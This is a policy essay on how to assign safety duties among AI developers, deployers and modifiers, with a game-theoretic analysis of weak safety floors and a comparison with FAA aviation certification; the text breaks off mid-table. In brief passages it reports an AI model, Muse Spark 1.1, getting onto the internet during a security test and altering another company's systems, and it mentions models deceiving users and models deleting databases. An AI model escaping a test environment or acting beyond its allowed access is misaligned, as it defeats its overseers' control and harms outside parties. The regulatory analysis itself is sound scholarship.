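Supporters of duties on deployers point out that a model can do little until someone connects it to data and tools. The founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, makes this case in *Responsibility follows control*. A model might write a command that deletes a database, but the command works only if the product's builders gave the model access. The builders can also require a person's approval, keep a record and make deletions reversible. The model's developer cannot make these choices for every product.

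The essay compares AI with driving. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars in many American states can be liable if they serve a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever could still have prevented the harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers do. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to post a job ad on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it. Deployers also have little ability to detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, such as deceiving its users.

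A shorter list of regulated uses, like the EU's list of high-risk ones, would avoid the worst of the Texas problem. Supporters can also divide the duties among those involved. *Responsibility follows control* proposes that developers test models, distributors check the origin and integrity of files, product builders control permissions, and users answer for deliberate misuse. A bipartisan group of US senators has moved in a similar direction, proposing civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

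Duties on deployers work well against accidents and careless automation, because deployers such as banks and hospitals want to obey the law and have something to lose. They work much less well against deliberate attacks. Someone who runs a model at home to commit fraud is already breaking the law. The threat of punishment may reduce fraud by deterring some fraudsters, but punishment after a biological attack would come too late.

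### Developers' responsibility for foreseeable modification

Another approach keeps the duty with developers but makes them consider what others will do with their models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a developer should reduce serious risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights. He objects to the US government's voluntary review because it apparently leaves out open-weight models.

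MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no reason why a decision to publish should exempt the newer model from the testing the older one needed.

Critics reply that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also fine-tune the safeguards out of closed models, and that a safeguard's weakness is no reason to leave it out. This is only partly convincing, since the developer of a closed model can still monitor use on its own servers and ban customers. A better answer is that developers can plan for modification by testing a model after removing its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and by filtering dangerous material from the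 training data.

Testing does little unless a bad result can stop a release. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft US bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which developers release weights where safe access is possible and otherwise wait.

*Responsibility follows control* would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that it would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. There would also have to be clear evidence that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move the release to another country. Fraud and ordinary abuse would never justify a block. By July 2026, the author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model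 met this test, but expected that one eventually would.

The second condition is hard for any single country to meet. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies, and he wants the United States to negotiate shared controls with China. He also thinks a ban would work better than critics expect, because it would apply to American model hubs and cloud companies and would push dangerous models onto the dark web. That would keep most businesses and casual users away from them, which helps with volume harms, but a determined attacker would still need only one copy.

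Open-weight developers complain instead that these duties suit companies that keep their weights private. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that a closed developer can show it took care because it can monitor customers and cut them off. A developer who has published the weights could be liable for a stranger's modification and have no clear way to comply. Some developers would respond by keeping their best models closed, leaving businesses dependent on a few suppliers.

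Careful drafting can answer part of this complaint. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that many bills assume one company controls everything that happens to its product. In California, open-source developers pointed out where this assumption failed, and lawmakers changed several proposals without abandoning their safety aims. Another difficulty is that American courts might treat model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes this question as unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

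The two sides are closer on testing than their public arguments suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that the government could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that it had never supported a ban on open weights. Capital Brief quotes his call for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should be needed to stop a release and who should pay if someone later misuses the model.

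### Defences outside the AI industry

The AI Frontiers commentary describes managing risk as a task that developers share with other groups. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media companies can remove content, security firms can repair software, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check who is buying. These protections work whichever model an attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

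DNA screening is one example of a defence outside the AI model. A model may explain how to make a virus, but an attacker still needs physical material. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and refuse or investigate a match. Anderljung and colleagues recommended such screening in 2023 alongside their licensing proposal, so supporting outside defences does not imply opposing regulation of developers. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that protections at later steps might be stronger.

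Defenders of open weights add that closed models are no substitute for such measures. In July, 235 companies signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, which said that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). One signatory, NVIDIA, sells chips that many people use to run open-weight models. The letter came after the release of Kimi K3 and after reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

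Amodei, whose company sells closed models, rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence supports him in at least some cases, such as hospitals that cannot install security fixes quickly. Software updates cannot protect a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, although websites can remove copies. DNA screening can also fail, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

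Supporters can reply that society needs these defences anyway, because nobody can recall the weights already in circulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that widespread dangerous models would justify massive spending on resilience. There is therefore a strong case for building defences whichever position one takes. Relying on them instead of developers' duties is harder to justify, because hospitals, software suppliers and DNA companies would have to be ready before the next release. Many of them will act only if someone pays them or a law requires it, so this position also needs legal duties, but on organisations outside the AI chain.

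### The scheme of Williams, Schuett and Anderljung

Anderljung returned to the subject in 2025 with Williams and Schuett, this time considering people who modify models. Williams and colleagues compare three options.

| Option | Examples | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | Register, update the documentation, test the modified model, report incidents | A regulator can act directly against a risky modification | The rules reach many small firms, which may lack the access or knowledge to find risks |
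| Duties on developers to limit risks from modification | Test what others could do to the model, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, restrict some changes | The number of regulated firms stays small | Many measures do not work for open weights, and the regulator may have no power over the modifier |
| No new duties | Publish voluntary guidance, or clarify when a modifier must compensate victims | Governments may not need new legislation | Modifiers can ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove who was at fault |

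Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine approaches in stages, starting with guidance now. Regulation of developers should require them to identify which modifications could create unacceptable risk and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should also investigate whether modified models are causing harm, and place duties on some modifiers if the guidance and developer rules prove insufficient.

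Placing duties only on developers would leave a loophole. A developer barred from training on dangerous data might set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Duties on one party may also change how much the other spends on safety, a problem economists have modelled.

To decide which modifiers to cover, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions.

1. Was the original model regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
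2. Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly alter the safeguards in a significant way? If so, the duties apply. A regulator could make an exception if the developer had shown that the model posed no unacceptable risk even without safeguards.
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risk? The developer might have warned against it, the new model might be much more capable in a high-risk field, or the modification might have used a great deal of compute.

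For the compute test, they suggest starting with a very high cutoff, such as 10% of the threshold at which a developer's model is regulated. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier example of fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still fall below it, using about 1/24,000 as much compute. But if the fine-tuning was meant to remove safeguards from a regulated model, the second question would cover it however little compute it used. This approach is a clear improvement on the EU's one-third test.

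A modifier covered by the scheme would have to register with the authority, saying which model it had modified, how, and what it planned to do with the result. It would also have to show that the risk was acceptable. It could do this by demonstrating that its changes did not undermine the developer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the original model is safe enough for a particular use. Otherwise, it could add new safeguards or confine the model to a restricted setting.

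Williams and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Modifiers may not know how much compute they used, so the amount of fine-tuning data might be a better measure. The third question relies on modifiers to judge risk themselves. Any rule narrow enough to spare most small firms will miss some dangerous changes. Some modifiers may not comply with the rule if they doubt that anyone will enforce it. Williams and colleagues also leave open whether model hubs and hosts need duties of their own.

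The first question could exclude many of the 1,055 producers. Training a model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2×10²³ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold. If only systemic-risk models were regulated, someone who removed this model's safeguards would have no duties under the rules. This limit is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but it does little about sexual deepfakes, which people can make with much weaker models.

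The word "knowingly" creates another gap. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and never tests its refusals will not know if the fine-tuning has weakened them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, companies have a reason not to look for those properties. Modifiers would have the same reason not to test for weakened refusals. Requiring everyone who modifies a regulated model to run a simple safety test would close the gap, but it would bring many harmless firms and hobbyists under the law.

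Criminals would not register, but the scheme would give an authority grounds to act against them once it found them. This could considerably reduce harms that add up over many cases of misuse. Protection against a single attacker would still depend mostly on what the original developer tested and decided before release.

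## An economic model of regulating developers, modifiers or both

A safety rule for modifiers can change what developers do, even if it doesn't apply to them. If the law guarantees that modifiers will make a product safe, the developer has less reason to spend money on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically that the final product can end up less safe than it would be with no rule. The paper models self-interested firms in a simplified game and uses no data on real companies, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

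### The order of play

The game builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), in which a developer and a modifier take turns improving an AI product and share the revenue. That version had no regulator and tracked only performance. Some modifiers improved the product, some sold it unchanged and some declined to use it. The 2025 version adds a regulator, tracks safety as well as performance, and has four steps.

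1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the modifier or both.
2. The developer and the modifier agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety or walks away.
4. The modifier adds more safety or walks away. If either party walks away, both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance, and the payoffs are

developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

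modifier's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where β₀ is the level of safety when the developer hands the product over, β₁ is the final level, r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The costs c₀ and c₁ multiply squared amounts, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, which is why both parties invest without any law.

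### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose that r = 1, c₀ = c₁ = 0.5, and the parties always split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5). Each party then receives 0.5 in revenue from each extra unit of safety. Adding x units costs a party 0.5x², so its marginal cost is x, and it stops at x = 0.5. Final safety is 1, and each party makes a profit of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.375.

The regulator now requires the modifier's product to reach 0.8, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.8. If the developer invests nothing, the modifier must reach 0.8 alone. The developer then earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.375. The modifier earns only 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.08, but that is still better than walking away.

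Without the floor, the developer would lose money by doing this, because the modifier would stop at 0.5 and the developer would earn 0.25. The floor protects the developer's revenue when the developer cuts its own safety work. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer as calling such regulation "a tool for the general provider to offload the safety burden", and mentions third-party safety audits as something a developer might cut.

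Two conditions determine which floors backfire in this example. For a floor θ, the developer must earn more by investing nothing:

0.5θ > 0.375, so θ > 0.75

The modifier must also be willing to do all the work:

0.5θ − 0.5θ² ≥ 0, so θ ≤ 1

Floors between 0.75 and 1 therefore reduce safety. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, and a floor of 1 or more cannot reduce safety because it requires at least as much as the parties would have reached anyway. When the modifier is willing to do all the safety work, the range of harmful floors is δr/(4c₀) wide, or 0.25 here, so a developer with a larger share of the revenue can cut back under a wider range of floors.

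Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both parties a share, some floor backfires. They call a floor "weak" if it is below the safety the product would have had without regulation. A regulator could easily set a weak floor by writing current industry practice into law with a small allowance for companies that lag behind.

### Bargaining over the split

The equal split simplifies the arithmetic, but in the paper the parties bargain over δ after they learn the floor, which can prevent the harm. If they choose the split with the largest combined payoff, they can reduce the developer's share to just under 40%. The developer then earns slightly more by investing than by stopping, and safety stays at 1 despite the floor of 0.8. With this kind of bargaining, only floors between about 0.88 and 1 backfire.

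In the paper's bargaining example, the floor is in the upper part of the range. With r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1, safety is 0.5 without regulation, and the floor is 0.49. The floor raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88%, barely changes its investment, and reduces the modifier's profit to zero. Safety falls by only 2%, so the floor affects who gets the money more than it affects safety. A real modifier might refuse such a deal, but Laufer and colleagues also found that a floor can backfire in simulations with three other bargaining rules.

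### Floors for the developer, or for both parties

The table returns to the equal split and compares different rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Modifier adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Modifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Modifier must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| Modifier must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.595 | 0 |
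| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.370 | 0.425 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and modifier 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

A floor for the developer alone raises safety, because the modifier still adds its usual 0.5. A strong floor for the modifier alone raises safety further, but the developer invests just enough to keep the modifier from leaving and takes all the profit. Floors for both achieve that same level of safety and leave the developer and the modifier better off than with no rule. Even a floor of 0.5 for the developer, which it already met, would stop the 0.8 floor from backfiring.

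A legal constraint can make both firms richer. Each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue, so both invest too little. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer had invested, the modifier would earn more by breaking its promise. The law makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

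The paper also has a numerical case with one developer and three modifiers, each working in a different field. When the regulator sets a floor of 1.2 for the modifiers only, safety falls in two of the three fields, as does total safety. Regulating only the developer improves safety slightly in every field. A floor of 0.8 for the developer and 1.2 for the modifiers keeps that improvement and also makes the least safe product safer. The case shows that a single standard for every modifier is difficult in practice, because the same standard may be strong in one field and weak in another.

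In a larger version of the model, the parties invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues simulated almost 50,000 games and again found that weak floors aimed mainly at the modifier backfired, while roughly balanced floors could benefit both parties. When improving both qualities together was much more expensive, the parties sometimes specialised. If only one party was regulated, it worked on safety and the other worked on performance.

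*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the economics of accident law. When several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them from the losses encourages that party to invest too little in reducing it.

These results are a stronger argument against moving duties from developers to modifiers than against regulating developers alone. EU law places duties on both developers and high-risk uses, which is fairly close to the arrangement that works best in the game. It comes closer to regulating only modifiers when a company builds a high-risk product on a model below the systemic-risk level.

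### Modifiers who break the rule or weaken safety

The paper assumes that every firm meets its floor. In the equal-split example, if the developer has invested nothing, a modifier earns 0.08 by meeting the floor of 0.8 and 0.125 by ignoring it and investing 0.5. It will comply only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 0.045. If the developer expects the modifier to ignore the rule, it still invests 0.5 and safety stays at 1. The worst outcome comes when the developer wrongly expects compliance and invests nothing. The modifier then invests only 0.5, and the product is half as safe as it would be without regulation.

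Modifiers in the game also cannot make a product less safe, but experiments show that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Accidental losses do not necessarily remove the backfiring effect. If every modification in the example reduced safety by 0.2 units, and both parties knew this, unregulated safety would be 0.8 and floors between about 0.55 and 0.8 would still backfire. A modifier who did not notice the loss could violate the floor without knowing it.

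Deliberate removal of safeguards is a bigger problem for the economic model, which assumes that customers will pay for more safety. Under that assumption, allowing modifiers to reduce safety would change little by itself, because they would have no reason to do it. The assumption fails for a "nudify" service, which earns money because its AI model does what safer ones refuse to do. Its operator would remove the developer's safeguards whenever the extra revenue exceeded the cost of removal, which is often very low. The developer's investment in safety would then matter only if it made removal harder, as filtering the training data can.

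The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related market failure, in which companies may spend too little on reducing harms that fall on other people, such as the victims of sexual deepfakes. The game's payoffs leave these people out, so a rule that makes both firms better off may not be good for society.

### Downloads without a contract

The revenue split best fits a closed model or a commercial agreement such as the one covering Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the developers of their Chinese open-weight models nothing, which corresponds to δ = 0.

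In the example, a developer with no share of the revenue would invest nothing in safety. The modifier would keep all the revenue and add a full unit of safety itself, so final safety would still be 1. A weak floor for the modifier could not backfire, because the developer would have no investment to withdraw. A floor for the developer would give it costs but no income, so it would not release the model.

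Real developers publish weights for other reasons, including reputation. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes this benefit in a related game, where it replaces contract revenue as a model becomes more open. A developer whose reputation depends on how well modified versions turn out again has a reason to leave the work to modifiers. If its reputation depends on the original release, a rule for modifiers gives the developer little reason to cut back on its own work.

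Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no agreement to renegotiate and does not intend to meet a floor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this group separately. In this model, sophisticated attackers remove the default safeguards and gain as much as they would from a model released without any. The safeguards deter some casual misusers, who are less persistent, but also hinder legitimate users. Withholding the weights delays only attackers who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, and may delay defenders for longer. The best release policy depends on the numbers Commey assumes.

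### A rival model in which weak floors do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing firms, and finds that safety floors do not backfire. A floor for the firms has no effect if they already exceed it. A higher floor makes them invest more, and the developer never responds by investing less. A floor for the developer does not reduce total safety investment either, although overly strict floors can drive firms away from AI or the developer out of the market.

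Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before it negotiates its fee. A safer AI model saves each customer some of the cost of meeting the floor, and the developer can charge for part of that saving. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the parties fix the developer's share before it decides how much to invest.

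The worked example supports this explanation. Suppose the parties wait until the developer has invested, then split equally whatever revenue remains after the modifier's costs. The developer adds 0.5 to the model's safety and the modifier adds 1, for a total of 1.5. A safety floor below 1.5 doesn't make the developer cut back, because any safety it leaves out raises the modifier's costs and lowers the profit they share. Weak rules for modifiers are therefore less worrying where developers can charge more for a model that makes compliance cheaper.

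Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, safety investment does not change, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. Additional liability can increase safety investment, but it also makes AI less profitable, which reduces it. An open-weight developer that charges no fee cannot pass its liability on, so the first result probably does not apply to it.

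Both papers are about ordinary commercial safety. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and, like Laufer and colleagues, assumes perfect enforcement. Neither paper tests its predictions against what developers did after a real law took effect.

### Rules that require openness

Requirements to make AI models more open can also backfire in related economic models. In the game by Qiu and colleagues, the regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify as open-source, and the developer can pay a penalty instead of meeting the standard. The developer complies only if the penalty exceeds what it would lose by opening the model. A demanding standard with a small penalty therefore costs the developer money without making the model more open. A moderate standard can benefit both the developer and the modifier when the original model performs poorly, because openness lets the modifier improve it a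 great deal.

Laufer and colleagues cite an earlier version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as finding that openness can backfire. As Qiu and colleagues summarise that version, partial openness could lead early modifiers to hold back their fine-tuning so that later rivals would benefit less from it. Everyone, including consumers, could end up worse off than with a closed model.

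The November 2026 version has a different mechanism. A developer may charge a low fee at first so that a company building on its model gains experience with it and stays. If the law requires full openness, a competitor's model becomes easier to adopt, and the developer may stop trying to keep the customer and raise its fee immediately. The customer then invests less in adapting the model, although openness has made adaptation cheaper. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience also helps it use the competitor's model.

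## How aviation certifies manufacturers, modifiers, airlines and repair stations

The economic models of AI safety rules assume that every firm obeys the rules that apply to it, but civil aviation regulators need staff to find out who is breaking them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this job. A Boeing 737 in airline service depends on separate approvals for its design, its factory, later alterations, the airline, the workshops that repair it, and the people who fly and maintain it.

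### The design and the factory

Before Boeing can sell a new type of airliner, it needs a type certificate, which approves the design. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the manufacturer to submit the design, test reports, and calculations showing that the aircraft meets the standards for airworthiness, noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If the design includes something new that the standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

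The factory then needs a production certificate. Boeing must name a manager responsible for all production and run a written quality system to ensure that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Anyone else who wants to build new 737s from that design needs both a licence from Boeing and the FAA's approval of their production. A company generally needs some form of approval to make even a small part if it knows, or should know, that someone is likely to fit it to a certified aircraft, although owners can make parts for their own aircraft.

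The designer's duties continue after the sale. Makers of two-engine airliners approved to fly far from any airport, and makers of their engines, must report to the FAA every month on how often engines shut down in flight across the worldwide fleet of those aircraft. If the aircraft may fly up to three hours from an airport, the makers must advise airlines on how to keep the rate at or below one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, it can require the designer to produce a fix and send the details to every operator.

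The FAA can suspend or revoke any of these certificates, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, after two crashes killed 346 people.

### How the rules separate minor and major changes

Suppose a company unconnected to Boeing wants to fit a satellite antenna to the roof of the 737. Its duties depend on how the change affects the aircraft. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and classes every other change as major. Drilling through the aircraft's skin to mount the antenna would probably be major, and swapping a reading light for a similar one would probably be minor.

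| Size of the change | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Minor | Approval by a method the FAA accepts, which can come before the company submits any data |
| Major | A supplemental type certificate, or an amended type certificate if the company holds the original |
| So extensive that the FAA must re-examine almost the whole aircraft | A new type certificate |

A supplemental type certificate approves the altered design. According to the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, it consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change. The antenna company therefore has to show that the change and every area of the aircraft it affects meet the rules, but it does not have to prove again that the wings are strong enough. If it lets another workshop use its certificate to alter an aircraft, it must give that workshop written permission.

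This test is better than the EU's compute threshold for AI modifiers because it is based on a change's effects. The aviation rules also address two problems that the EU threshold leaves open. First, small changes can add up, so the FAA also considers earlier design changes when it decides whether a new one is significant enough to need the latest safety standards. A change also counts as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certificate. Second, a small change can affect an important property. With some exceptions, any voluntary change that might make an airliner louder must meet the noise rules, even if it is otherwise minor. A similar AI rule could single out changes that weaken a model's refusals, however little training they took.

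Under FAA guidance, the holder of a type certificate must judge the effects of its own changes and classify them as major or minor, which gives the company some reason to call a borderline change minor. Engineers can at least weigh a part and calculate the load on a bracket, but a modifier who fine-tunes a language model has no comparable way to predict which of its abilities or refusals will change.

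### The airline, the workshop and the people

The airline needs its own operating certificate. It must satisfy the FAA that it has qualified managers, manuals, a training programme and a system for maintaining its aircraft, and it must complete trial flights before it carries passengers.

Airlines send much of their maintenance to outside workshops. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2016) found that 28 American airlines spent between 58% and 64% of their maintenance budgets on contractors from 2010 to 2014. A workshop needs a certificate to operate as a repair station. Under the eCFR's *Application for certificate*, it must submit a repair manual, a quality-control manual, a list of the items it wants to work on, the names of its managers and a description of its premises. FAA inspectors then take the applicant through a five-phase review, according to Aviation Maintenance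 Magazine's *Audit Initiated of FAA’s Oversight of Repair Station Certification Procedures*.

Under the rules in the eCFR, an airline that hires a certified repair station remains primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft and for how the maintenance is done. If the contractor fits a part badly, the FAA can act against both the airline and the contractor.

Individuals need certificates too. Mechanics must have at least 18 months' practical experience or training at an approved school, and must pass written, oral and practical tests. An airline captain normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, and must pass tests and regular medical examinations. Pilots and mechanics who lose their certificates lose the right to do their jobs, which gives them a personal reason to refuse an employer's request to cut corners.

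### How many certificate holders and inspectors there are

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* gives totals for the end of 2025.

| Who or what the FAA oversees | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved manufacturers | 1,312 |
| Certificates for airlines and other air operators | 7,066 |
| Certificates for air agencies, such as repair stations and flying schools | 6,693 |
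| Pilots, including 492,313 drone pilots | 1,435,296 |
| Mechanics and other certified people who are not pilots | 859,248 |
| Aircraft | 308,793 |

Repair stations make up most of the air agencies. There are more than 5,000 of them, some abroad, according to Gilbert's *Latest DOT IG Audit Underway of FAA Repair Station Oversight*. Modifiers are a much smaller group. AVweb's *DOT Watchdog To Audit FAA STC Process* reports that the FAA approved over 1,000 supplemental type certificates for more than 400 organisations in the nearly five years from January 2020.

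At the end of the 2025 fiscal year the FAA had 2,847 inspectors below the rank of supervisor. Of these, 980 worked on airlines, 1,616 on general aviation (most other civil flying) and 251 on manufacturing. The ratio of organisations to inspectors is

(1,312 + 7,066 + 6,693) / 2,847 ≈ 5.3

An airline with a thousand aircraft and a workshop with six employees each count as one in this average. The same inspectors also oversee about 800 certified individuals each.

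The FAA cannot quickly expand its workforce of inspectors. It hired 338 in the 2025 fiscal year and lost 424. Inspectors need considerable experience before they start, and the average recruit to the FAA's safety organisation is 46 years old. The agency competes with the companies it regulates for these people, and offers some recruits $25,000 to join.

### How the FAA copes with too few inspectors

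The FAA relies on people outside the agency for much of its work. The workforce plan lists 8,452 designees, about three for every inspector. They include engineers who approve designs, examiners who test pilots and doctors who check pilots' health. The FAA also allows 72 organisations to run units in which their own employees do certification work on its behalf.

Delegation brings in expertise that the government could not afford to hire, but it has company employees check their own employer's work. The 737 MAX crashes exposed the risk, because Boeing staff had done much of the certification work and FAA officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA has since set up clearer procedures for reporting companies that interfere with employees doing delegated work. An AI regulator that relied on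 laboratories to test their own models would face the same conflict of interest, with less experience than the FAA.

The FAA also concentrates its inspections on the organisations that seem riskiest. GAO describes a system, introduced from the 2015 fiscal year, that helps inspectors use safety data to decide what to examine. The system does not account for how much work a repair station does for airlines. GAO asked the FAA to add this in 2016, and the FAA was still refusing in March 2026. The FAA considers volume too subjective to be a useful measure of risk, and told GAO that using it might look like discrimination between businesses. GAO has the better argument, because a bad habit can do more damage at a repair station that overhauls engines for ten airlines than at one that works on two aircraft a year. A regulator of AI hosts would similarly have to decide whether to consider how much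 traffic a host handles when choosing which hosts to inspect.

Large companies must also run their own safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the measures work. Airlines have needed one for years, and in 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to most holders of production certificates. Companies whose production certificate is based only on a supplemental type certificate are exempt, so many modifiers avoid a requirement that the original manufacturer must meet.

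All of this depends on most companies wanting to comply. Under its compliance programme, the FAA assumes they do, tries to fix problems before they cause accidents, and keeps its toughest enforcement for deliberate violations. The assumption is reasonable for airlines, because a crash can ruin the company and kill its own staff, but not for people who deliberately remove safeguards from AI models.

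### What the auditors found

In February 2026 the Transportation Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. One-third of the positions in the responsible FAA office were vacant. Shepardson reports in Reuters that the office had four inspectors for about 521 Boeing 737s, or 130 aircraft per inspector, and three for 53 Boeing 767s, or about 18 per inspector. The FAA had been borrowing inspectors assigned to other aircraft to cover the 737s.

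The shortage affected the quality of inspections as well as their number. FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone an inspection if they can't do it in person. But Yamat (2026), in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*, reports that managers told inspectors to do some of these inspections remotely, for example by video, which makes it easier to miss a fault. The FAA then entered the results into the system it uses to choose what to inspect next. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that the FAA's risk models do not account for the extra uncertainty of a virtual inspection. A poor inspection can therefore make an airline look safer than it is and lead the FAA to send inspectors elsewhere.

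Inspectors also had trouble getting and using data from United's safety management system, which is supposed to make up for the small number of inspectors. If they cannot examine the airline's records properly, they have to take much of its self-assessment on trust.

The FAA accepted most of the Inspector General's recommendations and promised action by the end of 2026. United said it had long argued for giving the FAA enough resources. The FAA had reviewed the airline in 2024, after a series of incidents, and found no significant safety problems. The audit makes that result less reassuring, because an office with too few inspectors is more likely to miss problems.

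The Inspector General has also criticised the FAA's oversight of maintenance at American, Southwest and Allegiant, and Behm describes similar trouble at SkyWest, a regional airline. FAA inspectors there did not always follow the agency's guidance on violations, which could leave the airline unsure how serious a problem was. When the managers of the FAA's SkyWest office changed, the office lost much of its knowledge of the airline.

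A regulator that is short of staff can still waste inspectors' time if its offices do not coordinate. GAO found that some repair stations received around 50 visits a year from the FAA offices responsible for different airlines, on top of visits from the office responsible for the station itself. Inspectors also found it hard to make routine or unannounced visits to stations abroad.

Companies that modify aircraft complain that FAA approvals are slow and inconsistent. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported that many blamed a lack of FAA resources, and that some thought officials had become reluctant to approve complex modifications after the 737 MAX crashes. Congress ordered the Inspector General to audit how consistently the FAA handles supplemental type certificates, repair stations and technical standards for parts. The results of the first two audits were still unpublished when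 the third began in 2026, so the complaints remain plausible but unproven. This problem could be worse in the EU, because authorities in 27 countries will apply its rules for deployers.

The audits do not show that the system has failed, and the United audit does not show that a missed inspection caused any accident. Before a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. Certification probably deserves some of the credit, but better aircraft, better training and the airlines' own interest in safety also helped, and no one can tell from the audits how much each contributed. The audits do show that a well-established regulator with thousands of inspectors struggles to carry out the checks its own rules require.

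### The same ratio for the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has far fewer people. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Whether that is enough depends on whom the unit has to oversee.

| Group to oversee | Size | For each of the 36 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers in the United States | 5–10 | Fewer than 0.3 |
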